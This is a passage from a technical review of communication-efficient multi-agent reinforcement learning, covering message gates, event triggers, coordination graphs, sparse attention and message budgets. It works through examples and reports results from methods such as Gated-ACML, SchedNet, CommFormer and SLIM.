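Here m is the share of steps on which the agent sent, and η is the step size. In the example, suppose B = 0.2, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The agent sends on every step, so λ rises to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The agent then stops sending the messages worth 0.02 and sends on only 20% of steps, so λ stays at 0.08. If the rewards shrink to a tenth of their size, the agent stops sending altogether. λ then drops to 0.06 and then 0.04, and the agent starts sending the 20 useful messages again.

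With the multiplier, there is no need to guess a penalty for each message, but the limit can also be badly chosen. With a limit of 0.5, the agent would use the extra room to send messages worth 0.02. The limit also holds only on average. If ten agents each send on a random 10% of steps, two or more send at once on 26% of steps. Agents that notice the same event will send at once more often. If a radio channel can carry only one message at a time, the team needs a rule for choosing which agent sends.

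### Training the gate on estimated value

Mao and colleagues give the gate its own training signal, separate from the reward. Their system, Gated-ACML, first trains with all gates open until its critic gives reasonable estimates of the return. The critic then compares what agent i would do with and without communication:

ΔQ = Q(aᵢ with communication, others' actions) − Q(aᵢ without communication, same others' actions)

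If ΔQ is above a threshold T, the label Y is 1; otherwise it is 0. The gate's probability p learns to predict this label by minimising the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

L = −[Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)]

Backpropagation works here because the loss depends on p itself, before the yes-or-no step. During execution, the agent sends if p is above 0.5.

Mao and colleagues set T in two ways. They can sort recent values of ΔQ and set T at a chosen percentile, for example so that 70% of messages fall below it. This lets the designer choose the amount of communication directly, without setting a penalty for sending messages. Or they can set T to a moving average of ΔQ, so that it adapts as the task changes. But then a message can be sent because its ΔQ is above average, even if all the messages are nearly worthless.

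The table shows results from 2019 with the moving threshold. The tasks are driving through a junction, routing data packets and setting the power of Wi-Fi access points. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Messages sent | Reward with the gate | Reward when always sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, 4 cars | 23.9% | −14.6 | −37.6 |
| Junction, 16 cars | 25.8% | −2,101.1 | −2,824.9 |
| Packet routing, simple | 33.6% | 0.288 | 0.317 |
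| Wi-Fi, simple | 41.9% | 0.610 | 0.665 |

In the routing and Wi-Fi tasks, the agents cut their messages by more than half and lost 8–9% of their reward. In the junction task, the reward rose. Mao and colleagues suggest that messages from cars far from the junction had made the other drivers too cautious. Collisions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.4 per run with 4 cars and from 7.2 to 11.3 with 16, but the reward still increased because the cars got through faster and the task penalizes delay heavily.

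With the fixed threshold, removing 28% of the messages in the simple routing task raised the reward by about 5%. Removing 79% lowered it by 14%, and removing all of them lowered it by 59%, so the agents had kept the messages that mattered most.

The gate learns from examples that the critic labels, so it works well only if the critic is accurate. None of the methods learned the hardest routing task, so the labels there were useless and the number of messages was almost random.

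The formula for ΔQ also leaves out how a message helps its receivers. It keeps the teammates' actions the same in both terms, so it measures only how communication improves the sender's own action. In the bridge problem, the scout takes the open bridge with or without communication, so ΔQ is 0 and the gate would close, even when the message is worth 10 to the team. The label suits cars at a junction better, because when one car needs to know about the others, they usually need to know about it too.

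### Letting only some agents speak

*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) presents SchedNet, which allows only k agents to broadcast at each step. Each agent calculates a weight from its own observation, and the agents with the k highest weights broadcast. Kim and colleagues note that the protocol Wi-Fi devices use to share a channel could make this selection without a central controller.

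Picking the highest weights is a discontinuous step, like a gate, so Kim and colleagues train a critic to estimate the return from the full state and all the weights. Because the weights can vary smoothly, training can use the critic's gradient to adjust them toward a higher estimated return. A separate policy gradient trains the networks that produce the messages and choose the actions.

A 2019 test of SchedNet, which learns which agents should speak, had four predators chase a moving prey. Only one predator could speak per step, which cut messages by three quarters. One predator saw a 5-by-5 area and the others saw 3-by-3 areas. SchedNet performed 43% better than a team that took turns speaking. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view spoke 14 times and the others 3, 4 and 4 times. In a second task, where each of two agents could see only the other's situation, SchedNet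 did 32% better than turn-taking. Teams with unlimited communication did better still in both tasks.

The rule for choosing the speaker mattered a great deal. When Kim and colleagues picked the speaker at random, favoring agents with higher weights, the predators did little better than those that took turns speaking or never communicated.

A fixed number of speakers keeps the channel from overloading, but it doesn't adapt to the team's needs. With a limit of one, an agent speaks even if nobody has news, and if two agents have urgent news, one must wait. An agent also sets its weight without knowing whether its teammates have already seen what it has seen.

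### Asking when unsure

Triggers also avoid the open-gate problem, but with a rule that keeps an agent silent whether or not silence earns any reward. The designer then has to choose a threshold instead of a penalty for sending messages.

*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) introduced variance-based control, in which the receiver starts the exchange. Each agent estimates the value of its actions from its own observations. If the best action's value exceeds the second best's by at least a threshold δ₁, the agent acts without asking the others. Otherwise, it broadcasts a short request. For example, if the values are 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8 and the threshold is 1.0, the gap is 2.2, so the agent sends no request.

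A teammate replies only if the variance among the numbers in its message is at least δ₂. The message has one number for each of the receiver's actions, and the receiver adds these numbers to its own values for those actions. A reply of (2, 2, 2) would raise every action's value equally and leave the choice unchanged, whereas (0, 3, 0) could change it. Training penalizes this variance, so agents learn to send uneven messages only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

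Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on six StarCraft II battles. The share of agent pairs that communicated at each step ranged from 4.3% to 36.2%, compared with 33% to 67% for SchedNet, whose share they had set in advance. They report win rates about 20% higher on average than those of the methods they compared it with. In some battles, the team won more often than agents that always communicated. In a battle of six units against eight, most messages came at the start, when the units lined up along the edge of the map so that the enemy couldn't surround them. Communication resumed briefly when some units died and left gaps in the line.

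Zhang and colleagues had to search for suitable thresholds in each battle. The requests carry no data, but they still take up time on a shared radio channel.

A more basic weakness is that an agent can be confident and wrong. In the bridge problem, the partner values the left bridge at 8 and the right one at 2. The gap of 6 is large, so the partner doesn't ask, and the protocol doesn't let the scout volunteer that the right bridge is open. The team earns 8 on average instead of the 9.4 it could earn if the scout spoke up.

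### Sending when the message changes

The same three researchers later moved the decision to the sender. In temporal message control, which Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020) describe in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*, an agent sends when its message has changed enough since the last one it sent. At each step, the sender does the following:

1. It calculates its current message m and compares it with its last sent message, m_last.
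2. It broadcasts m if the distance between the two, ‖m − m_last‖, is at least δ, or if more than w steps have passed since its last broadcast.
3. If it has broadcast, it stores m as the new m_last.

The receiver follows its own rule:

1. It stores each message that arrives, replacing the previous one from that sender.
2. It marks a stored message as expired if no replacement has come for more than w steps.
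3. It adds all unexpired messages to its own action values and takes the action with the highest total.

When a teammate is silent, the receiver assumes that the teammate's last message still holds. Once that message expires, the receiver acts as if the teammate had sent nothing.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with δ = 2. Agent 2 last sent (2, −3, 0), and its message is now (2, −3, 1). The distance between the two is 1, which is below δ, so agent 2 doesn't send the new message. If the message becomes (2, 0, 1), the distance from the last one sent is 3.16 and agent 2 sends it. Agent 1 has values of (1.8, 0.1, 1.2) and adds the messages it holds, including an unexpired (−1, 2, 4) from agent 3. Its totals are (2.8, 2.1, 6.2) if agent 2's message arrives and (0.8, 2.1, 5.2) if it is lost. In both cases agent 1 takes the third action, which has the highest total.

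A lost message can do more harm when the sender records it as sent, because the sender may then stay silent until the next large change or the time limit while the receiver keeps using older information.

Even a small change in a teammate's message can change which action is best if two actions are almost equally good. Suppose an agent's own values are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and it has stored the message (2.3, 2.8, 0.2). The totals are (2.8, 2.9, 0.3), so it takes the second action. The teammate's message has since changed to (2.4, 2.7, 0.2), a distance of only 0.14, but the totals would now be (2.9, 2.8, 0.3), which makes the first action better. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training, one that penalizes messages that change within a window of w steps and one that rewards a large gap between the best and second-best actions. The second term makes choices more stable, but it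 rewards a large gap even if the preferred action is wrong.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on tasks that included StarCraft battles. They report win rates 23% higher on average than existing methods, with up to 80% less communication. When the communication channel was very unreliable, their agents still won many battles, while the other methods' win rates fell almost to zero.

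### Sending when a prediction fails

A trigger based on change wastes messages when the change is predictable. Suppose a robot tries to move forward at every step and succeeds 80% of the time, as in the doorway problem. If it reports every change of position, it sends a message on 80% of steps. If its teammate instead assumes that every move succeeds, the robot has to send a correction only on the 20% of steps when a move fails. To know when to send a correction, the sender must make the same prediction as the receiver, using only information that the receiver also has. The savings disappear if the prediction is usually wrong.

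Han, Dastani and Wang (2023) take a model-based approach in *Model-based Sparse Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Canesse and colleagues classify this approach as event-triggered communication, along with variance-based control and ETCNet, a network that Hu, Zhu and colleagues designed for channels with limited bandwidth. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Event-Triggered Integrated Communication and Control with Graph Information Bottleneck Optimization* that an ETCNet agent uses past as well as current data to decide whether to send, and that receivers reuse the last message when no new one arrives. They object that Hu's team doesn't explain in detail how to set the threshold.

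Their own trigger has a threshold that falls over time. A network takes in the agent's current observation and the one from its last transmission. A score κ compares the result with the agent's latest estimate of the whole team's situation, and the agent sends if

κ > cζᵗ, where c > 0 and 0 < ζ < 1

With c = 1 and ζ = 0.95, for instance, the threshold would be 0.60 at step 10 and 0.08 at step 50. Wang and colleagues lower it because errors from missed updates build up, so agents should send messages more often later on. But the threshold depends only on time, so an important event early in the task may fail to trigger a message, and a quiet period near the end may trigger many.

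Wang and colleagues have receivers treat silence as a vector of zeros so that they don't rely on outdated messages. In temporal message control, receivers reuse old messages instead. This makes sense for information that stays true for a while, such as a teammate's destination, but less so for the position of a fast drone.

Wang and colleagues also penalize messages in the reward, with a weight of 0.1 compared with 1 for the task. They tested the trigger on seven simulated drones flying in formation, with four communication ranges.

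| Communication range | Volume without the trigger | Volume with the trigger | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 m | 874.95 | 846.32 | 3.3% |
| 2.4 m | 950.84 | 880.47 | 7.4% |
| 2.7 m | 1,086.77 | 994.17 | 8.5% |
| 2.8 m | 955.89 | 931.34 | 2.6% |

They report that the trigger also improved the performance of several existing methods. It reduced communication much less than in the StarCraft tests, although these drones already exchanged messages only with neighbours in range. Wang and colleagues report results for only one communication penalty, so it is unclear whether a higher one would have reduced communication further without harming the formation.

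### Sending when agents disagree

Kaman replaced IC3Net's gate with a trigger based on disagreement. Each agent turns its internal state into eight probabilities, which Kaman calls its belief. These have no fixed meaning, because the network learns them only through the reward. Agent i sends to agent j if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs at the previous step exceeds a threshold ε:

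Σₖ bᵢ(k) log(bᵢ(k) / bⱼ(k)) > ε

With two categories instead of eight, beliefs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of 0.37. The agent would send if ε were 0.3 but not if it were 0.5.

Kaman tested several thresholds with ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, using the mixed reward. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Rule | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net's learned gate | 75.3 | 31% |
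| ε = 0.1 | 75.5 | 28% |
| ε = 0.3 | 74.2 | 35% |
| ε = 0.5 | 73.8 | 42% |
| ε = 1.0 | 75.6 | 35% |

Kaman explains that agents communicate almost constantly if the threshold is too low and too rarely if it is too high. The best setting saves only 1.5 steps, about as much as results vary between training runs, though the gain in success rate is clearer. On a 10-by-10 grid, IC3Net did slightly better than the trigger at every threshold.

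The trigger didn't reduce communication either. At the best threshold, agents sent about 38% of the time, more often than with IC3Net's gate. In Simple Spread, they sent at every step even with a threshold of 10, so the higher reward that Kaman reports there must come from other changes to the network.

As written, the rule would also keep every agent silent on the first step, because all agents start with the same belief and identical beliefs have a divergence of zero. Kaman states the opposite, that all agents communicate on the first step because they share the same belief.

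Finally, an agent can compare its belief with a teammate's only if the teammate sends that belief. A belief of eight probabilities is only about 6% of the size of the full internal state of 128 numbers. But if agents exchange beliefs at every step, they transmit just as often, and a shared radio channel is as crowded as before.

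## Choosing which agents exchange messages

Gates and triggers determine when an agent sends a message, but in many of these designs the message goes to every teammate, including those that have no use for it. A team can reduce communication further by sending each message only to the teammates that need it.

### Two kinds of graph

A communication graph has a link from one agent to another if the first may send messages to the second. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), for example, uses a graph of the links available at each moment, and information can travel over several links. A coordination graph has an edge between two agents if the team must evaluate their actions together because the best action for one depends on what the other does.

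The two graphs need not share any edges. Suppose two robots approach the doorway from opposite sides and can't radio each other, but a lookout above the door can talk to both. Only the robots can collide, so the coordination graph has a single edge, between them. The communication graph has two edges, one from the lookout to each robot.

Agents can coordinate over an edge without exchanging messages. *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) notes that if agents have enough knowledge in common, each can run its own copy of the calculation and carry out its part of the answer. Recent papers often merge coordination with communication. For example, *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "coordination graph" for the pairs of agents that exchange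 information.

### A sum of pairwise values

In a coordination graph, the value of a joint action is a sum of individual and pairwise terms:

Q(a) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. Every term also depends on the state, which the formula omits. Twenty agents with 10 actions each have 10²⁰ joint actions, too many to list. A pair has 100 combinations, so a graph with all 190 pairs needs 19,000 pairwise entries, and a chain of 19 edges needs 1,900. The individual terms add 200 entries in both cases. But the formula can't exactly represent a value that depends on three agents at once, such as the value of lifting a box that takes three robots to lift.

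The agents still have to find the joint action with the highest total. They can do this by passing messages along the edges, with a method called max-plus or max-sum. Agent i sends agent j one number for each of j's actions:

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σₖ μₖᵢ(aᵢ)]

The last sum covers i's neighbours other than j. If the graph has no cycles, the number is the most that i and the agents connected to j through i can contribute when j takes action aⱼ.

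Suppose three robots can each go or wait. Going is worth 3 to Robot 1, 5 to Robot 2 and 3 to Robot 3, and waiting is worth nothing. Robot 2 shares a crossing with each of the others, and the team loses 20 for each pair that collides. Robots 1 and 3 can't collide, so the graph is the chain 1–2–3.

1. Robot 1 sends Robot 2 the numbers 0 for "go" and 3 for "wait", because Robot 1 can earn its 3 only if Robot 2 waits. Robot 3 sends the same.
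2. Robot 2 adds these to its own values. Going totals 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 and waiting totals 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so it waits.
3. Robot 2 sends Robot 1 the numbers 3 for "go" and 5 for "wait", which include what Robot 3 can earn. Robot 1's totals are 3 + 3 = 6 and 0 + 5 = 5, so it goes. Robot 3 does the same.

The team earns 6, although Robot 2 had the most to gain from going and Robots 1 and 3 never exchanged a message. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) points out that the method relies on the value being a plain sum.

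### Trees and cycles

On a graph without cycles, the messages converge after a finite number of steps and the resulting joint action is optimal. If several joint actions tie, the agents must also choose their actions in an agreed order. A chain of 20 agents needs only 38 messages, one in each direction along each edge, but coordination is slow because information must cross 19 edges in turn to get from one end to the other.

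If the graph of agents contains cycles, message passing is not guaranteed to settle on the best joint action. An agent's message travels around the cycle and returns as part of what the agent receives, so the message values can grow without limit or the chosen actions can keep changing. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message to stop the growth, and keep the best joint action found so far. In a team without a central computer, agents need to exchange further messages to check whether a joint action is the best so far.

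An older method, variable elimination, finds the optimal joint action on any graph. It removes agents one at a time and records each agent's best response to its neighbours' actions, but removing an agent can create new dependencies among those neighbours. In tests from 2006 with 15 agents, five actions and about five neighbours per agent, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds per joint action, compared with 0.01 seconds for max-plus. With ten actions, variable elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 densest graphs. A version of max-plus that stored the best joint action found so far still found near-optimal joint actions.

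That speed depends on messages taking little time to send. Kok and Vlassis ran 100 iterations on graphs with up to 37 edges. On a real network, agents in the densest graphs would have to send 7,400 messages to choose one joint action. Kok and Vlassis note that stopping earlier loses little. According to *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021), learning methods usually run fewer than ten iterations.

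### Edges by hand, or all of them

In sparse cooperative Q-learning, which Kok and Vlassis developed, a designer draws the graph and the agents learn the values on its edges. After each step, the agents update the value of an edge by

Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α [Rᵢ/nᵢ + Rⱼ/nⱼ + γ Qᵢⱼ(s′, aᵢ*, aⱼ*) − Qᵢⱼ]

Rᵢ is agent i's own reward, nᵢ is its number of neighbours, and a* is the best joint action in the next state s′. The agents find a* by message passing. Each agent divides its reward equally among its edges.

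Kok and Vlassis tested this on one-step problems with 12 agents and 17 million joint actions. On the sparsest graphs, the agents reached 98.6% of the best possible reward, compared with 87.0% for agents that learned separately. On the densest graphs, they reached 92.6%, hardly more than the 91.0% from trying joint actions at random and remembering the best. A variant that used information from all of an agent's edges in each update reached 96.5% on the densest graphs. The agents that used a graph had a large advantage because they were given the one that generated the rewards, which a designer of a real system would have to guess.

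In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) connected every pair of agents, so they did not have to guess which pairs to connect. A single neural network estimates each pair's payoffs from the two agents' histories, so experience with one pair improves the estimates for the others.

In the main test of pairwise terms, eight predators hunt eight prey. Two predators that try to catch the same prey together earn 10, and one that tries alone loses 2. If a teammate joins in only one time in ten, as may happen early in training, an attempt earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, so agents with only individual terms learn never to try. A pairwise term can store the 10 for "both try" separately from the −2 for "one tries". With all pairs connected, every training run succeeded.

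When Böhmer and colleagues connected the predators in a line, a star or a ring, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. They suggest that the few early catches in the failed runs involved predators that did not share an edge, so no pairwise term recorded the reward. A sparse graph can therefore prevent a team from discovering that it needs one of the missing edges.

In a second task, a signal in one corner showed whether catching prey would currently earn or lose a point. A predator near the signal could influence the other predators' choices because the payoff for each pair depended on what both had seen, so these edges also served as communication links. On the StarCraft maps, pairwise terms made little difference, and Böhmer and colleagues concluded that those battles probably don't contain the problem that the terms solve.

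### Keeping the edges that matter

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, estimate payoffs for all pairs and then keep only some edges at each step. They score an edge by how much agent j's action can change the payoff when agent i's action stays the same:

ζᵢⱼ = max over aᵢ of Var over aⱼ of [qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

When Robot 1 goes through the doorway, the payoff is −20 if Robot 2 also goes and 0 if it waits, so the variance is 100. When Robot 1 waits, the payoff is 0 either way, so the variance is 0. The score of the edge between the two robots is the larger variance, 100. Two robots in far corners have a score of 0. The agents keep a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores, and run max-sum on them.

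The argument for this rule is that removing a message that varies little between actions probably won't change an agent's choice. An agent adds up the messages it receives for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the other messages give 5 for going and 3 for waiting. Adding a message of 0.5 for going and 1.5 for waiting still leaves going ahead, but adding one of 0 and 4 puts waiting ahead. An edge's message usually varies little if its payoffs do. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that both agents keep their actions when the edge is removed, and the bound rises as ζ falls.

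The printed formula can't be a probability, though, because it divides a squared payoff by a payoff to the fourth power, so its value changes with the units of the reward and can exceed 1. It also covers removing only one edge, while the method removes many at once. The argument supports removing low-scoring edges first, but not any particular number of removals.

Two agents can have a high score without needing to coordinate. Suppose agent j earns 10 for one action and 0 for the other, whatever agent i does, and the network stores this reward in the pair's payoff instead of in j's individual term. The variance of that payoff is then 25, although i's best action doesn't depend on j.

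Wang and colleagues tested the method on six coordination problems, which they published as a benchmark called MACO. They searched for the share of edges that worked best for each problem.

| Task | Agents | What the agents must do | Communication saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 15 | Scan the same target together | 90% |
| Aloha | 10 | Avoid sending at the same time as a neighbour | 80% |
| Pursuit | 10 | Catch prey in pairs | 70% |
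| Disperse | 12 | Send enough agents to the hospital that needs them | 60% |
| Hallway | 12 | Arrive at the same moment as the rest of the group | 50% |
| Gather | 5 | Meet at the right one of three places | 30% |

The savings are smallest in Gather, where the reward depends on every agent. In Sensor, performance rose and then fell as Wang and colleagues added edges, and the sparse graph beat the all-pairs graph. They suspect that a network estimates many payoffs badly when it has to estimate one for every pair. In Hallway, the all-pairs graph did better. In StarCraft, an all-pairs version with the same network design matched the sparse graph after 5 million training steps, so the sparse graph mainly made learning faster there.

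Scoring each edge separately can also leave cycles in the graph, which can keep max-sum from finding the best joint action, and can leave some agents with no edges. *Cyclicity-Regularized Coordination Graphs* (Järnefelt, Kallel and D'Eramo, 2024) shows a case in Gather where one of five agents has no edge to the rest and goes to the wrong place, so the team misses the full reward.

They correct the score by treating the graph as an electrical network in which every edge is a resistor of 1 ohm:

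ξᵢⱼ = ζᵢⱼ / (1 − Ωᵢⱼ)

Ωᵢⱼ is the resistance between the two agents over all routes. If the edge is the only route, Ωᵢⱼ is 1 and the score is infinite, so the edge stays. In a triangle, a second route lowers Ωᵢⱼ to ⅔, so the score is only three times ζ. The agents remove the lowest-scoring edge, recalculate the scores and repeat, or remove several edges at a time to save computation.

In 1,000 random problems with 11 agents, removing 82% of the edges this way always left a tree, on which max-sum made no errors. With the variance score alone, max-sum made errors in over 5% of cases. This test compares max-sum with the best joint action on the reduced graph, so it doesn't measure what the team loses by removing the edges. In Gather, where the results include that loss, the corrected score performed about as well with 40% of the edges as the variance score did with 70%.

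### Learning who should talk to whom

Other methods learn communication links directly, without pairwise payoffs. Many use attention, in which each agent scores every teammate, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the teammates' messages with those weights. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TarMAC, in which agents use attention to learn both what to send and whom to address.

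Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to weights, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so every weight is above zero and every link stays in use. Designers could keep only the k largest weights, but this cutoff blocks gradients much as a yes-or-no gate does. *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* (Sun, Shen and How, 2020) instead builds on sparsemax, which picks the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores.

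| | Teammate A | Teammate B | Teammate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sparsemax weight | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

If A's score rises by 0.1, its sparsemax weight rises smoothly to 0.75, so backpropagation can adjust the scores of A and B. C's weight stays at exactly zero until its score passes 0.5, so training gets no direct signal about whether C's message would have helped. C's score can still change, because the same network produces all the scores. Sun and colleagues first rescale the scores with a learned function, so the number of links can change with the situation.

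In 2020 they tested this on two teams of simulated robots. One team of 30 had to cover a set of landmarks, and one of 20 had to form two pentagons. Both teams learned faster and succeeded more often than teams with softmax attention. In the pentagon task, the robots split into two groups with few links between them, and each group's links resembled a star, with one robot linked to each of the others. A star connects a group with the fewest possible links and keeps any two members at most two links apart, which matches the two rounds of messages the robots exchanged per step.

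*Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents CommFormer, which learns one communication graph during training and keeps it. The designer sets S, the share of possible links that the graph uses. With ten agents and S = 0.4, each agent picks four of the ten entries in its row of a table of scores α. That allows 210¹⁰, or about 10²³, different graphs, which is too many to try them all.

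Hu and colleagues treat the choice as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the best network parameters for a given graph, and the outer one is to find the graph that performs best with those parameters. Solving the inner problem fully for every graph would take too long, so training alternates between them:

1. It adds random noise to the scores α and gives each agent the k links with the highest results.
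2. It runs the team with only those links. For a missing link, the attention score is minus infinity, so the weight is zero.
3. It takes one gradient step on the network parameters.
4. It takes one gradient step on α, using separate runs of the task.

The fourth step works because a softmax over the noisy scores smoothly approximates the yes-or-no choice, as relaxed sampling does for a single gate. The noise also makes agents sometimes try lower-scoring links during training, which may turn out to be useful. During execution there is no noise, and each agent keeps its k highest-scoring links.

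CommFormer with 40% of the links nearly matched a fully connected version in StarCraft. Some delay remained because the agents choose their actions one after another, and a later agent can take into account the choices of earlier agents it has links with. Ten agents may therefore need up to ten turns within a single time step.

### Fixed links and changing links

A fixed graph suits a team whose members keep the same relationships, such as neighbouring machines on a production line. It suits cars at a junction less well, because different pairs meet at different times. Suppose ten cars repeatedly drive through a junction, where any of the 45 pairs may meet. If the team fixes links between 18 pairs, or 40% of them, two cars that meet at random have no link 60% of the time and can't warn each other. If links can change, the team may need only one at a time, between the two cars approaching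 the junction.

Hu and colleagues object that methods that change which agents are linked assume any agent could contact any other, which requires a channel between every pair. This objection is strong if each channel is a cable, but it matters less for cars with radios, where one radio can reach many cars and the main constraint is airtime.

One compromise keeps the learned graph but adds a gate that lets each agent decide, from its current observation, whether to receive messages over its links. In most tasks, this version did about as well as the one without the gate. But in a task where some agents search for prey and others must capture it, the team needed 15.7 steps with the gate and 7.6 without. The capturing agents see nothing, so they have little basis for deciding when to receive messages.

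Most recent work favours graphs that change. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) lists several new methods whose graphs adapt as the team and the task change. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how important a message is from whether to send it. Attention weights measure only importance, so the paper's method instead trains a policy to select which links carry messages in each round.

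Duan and colleagues let the density of links differ within and between groups of agents. During training, each possible link has a learned score μ and a penalty that includes the term μ²/(2σ²), where σ is larger for links within a group. For example, if σ is 1 within groups and 0.5 between them, this term for a link with a score of 1 is 0.5 within a group and 2 between groups. A link between groups must therefore help the team more to be kept. The method gave the best results on maps where agents have different roles, worked with up to 100 agents, and added 3.8% to the running time.

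### What it takes to build the graph

To choose which agent to listen to, an agent may need information from the agents it leaves out. For example, a driver who can listen to only one of nine other cars would like to pick the one about to enter the crossing, but may not know which one that is without first hearing from the cars.

Scoring a pair with the variance rule requires both agents' histories, even if the pair ends up without an edge. If 20 agents keep 19 of their 190 possible edges and run five iterations of max-sum, they send 19 × 2 × 5 = 190 messages instead of 1,900. But if each agent first sends its history to every other agent separately, that adds 380 messages. Once every agent has all the histories, each can run max-sum by itself, so the 190 messages are unnecessary.

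If a central computer could collect the 20 histories and send back 20 actions, a sparse graph can save only computation, and it doesn't always do so. Järnefelt and colleagues timed 1,000 joint decisions by 12 agents in Hallway. The all-pairs graph took 2.2 seconds, the variance rule took 2.5, and their own method took between 2.9 and 3.4. The sparse methods were slower because choosing which edges to remove took longer than using them all.

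Attention can also require communication that is easy to overlook. In the design that Sun and colleagues use, a score depends on a list of 128 numbers from each of the two agents, and the message also contains 128 numbers. If an agent has to receive a teammate's list to find out that the weight is zero, it receives as many numbers as it would have in the message.

Duan and colleagues build their first graph from all the agents' observations. Their 3.8% figure measures running time and excludes the data that agents would have to transmit to build the graph. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) notes that if a separate program builds the graph during execution, every agent needs a perfect connection to that program. MAGE-X, a method presented as distributed, still needs central control during execution, according to the survey.

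CommFormer avoids this overhead by choosing its links before execution, but it can't adapt them to which agents meet. Cars could instead choose partners based on less data, such as short position broadcasts, or talk to every car in radio range if distant cars hardly affect them. A team can also rebuild its graph less often. If the 20 agents share their histories only every 20 steps, the 380 messages average out to 19 per step. That may work for slow warehouse robots, but a car can reach and leave the crossing before the next update.

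## Message size, total cost and team performance

A method that cuts the number of messages by 90% may not reduce total communication. If an agent that used to send one number on each of 100 steps now sends 64 numbers on each of ten steps, it sends 90% fewer messages but more than six times as many numbers. Similarly, if a team drops half its links and information then has to travel through a third agent, the team needs a second round of messages. A method can use fewer messages, links, rounds or bits by using more of another, so a cut in one is a saving only if increases in the others don't cancel it out.

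### Two protocols with the same budget

Canesse and colleagues limit communication with a single budget, σ × k × d ≤ β, where σ is the share of the team an agent addresses, k is the number of rounds per step and d is the number of values per message. For example, an agent with 20 teammates and a budget β of 8 could send 32 values to a quarter of its teammates once per step (0.25 × 1 × 32 = 8), or 2 values to all of them in each of four rounds (1 × 4 × 2 = 8). In both cases, its teammates receive a total of 160 values from it per step.

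The real costs can still differ. Suppose that each value takes 32 bits, that every packet also carries a 256-bit header with addresses and error checks, and that the network loses 10% of packets. (These figures are invented.)

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Packets over separate links | 5 | 80 |
| Bits over separate links | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Transmissions by radio broadcast | 1 | 4 |
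| Bits by radio broadcast | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Rounds to wait for before acting | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a teammate gets everything meant for it | 90% | 66% |

Over separate links, protocol B needs four times as many bits, and 80% of them are headers. Over radio, one transmission reaches every teammate in range, so both protocols send the same number of bits, but under protocol B the agent has to access the channel four times in one step. However, a lost packet removes only 2 values under protocol B, instead of 32.

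Besides headers, delays and lost packets, β leaves out routing, competition for the channel and quantisation (storing each value in fewer bits). A value counts the same towards β whether it takes 32 bits or four. β also doesn't account for the steps when a good gate stops a team's agents from sending messages.

### When a shorter message shrinks the agent's own memory

In IC3Net, the 128 numbers that summarise what an agent has observed are also its message. If a designer cuts the message to 8 numbers, the agent has only those 8 numbers to base its own actions on. Canesse and colleagues call this a double penalty. A team with short messages may therefore do badly because each agent keeps too little information about its own situation, even if the messages contain everything its teammates need.

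Their own design, SLIM (Subdivided Lightweight Inter-agent Messaging), keeps the two apart:

1. A network encodes the agent's observation as a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the message size.
2. A second network compresses this list into d numbers, which the agent broadcasts.
3. An attention block combines the messages that have just arrived. In tasks where past observations matter, it also covers a cache of all earlier messages, labelled by sender and time.
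4. The policy chooses an action from the agent's own uncompressed list and the output of the attention block.

Canesse and colleagues compared SLIM with CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and CommFormer at seven budgets, doubling from β = 1 to β = 64. They trained each design with four random seeds at each budget, for about 600 training runs in total. The table shows the averages at the largest budget. In the Navigation task, agents that can't see one another must reach separate goals without colliding.

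| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps, lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (% success) | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Traffic Junction, medium (% success) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
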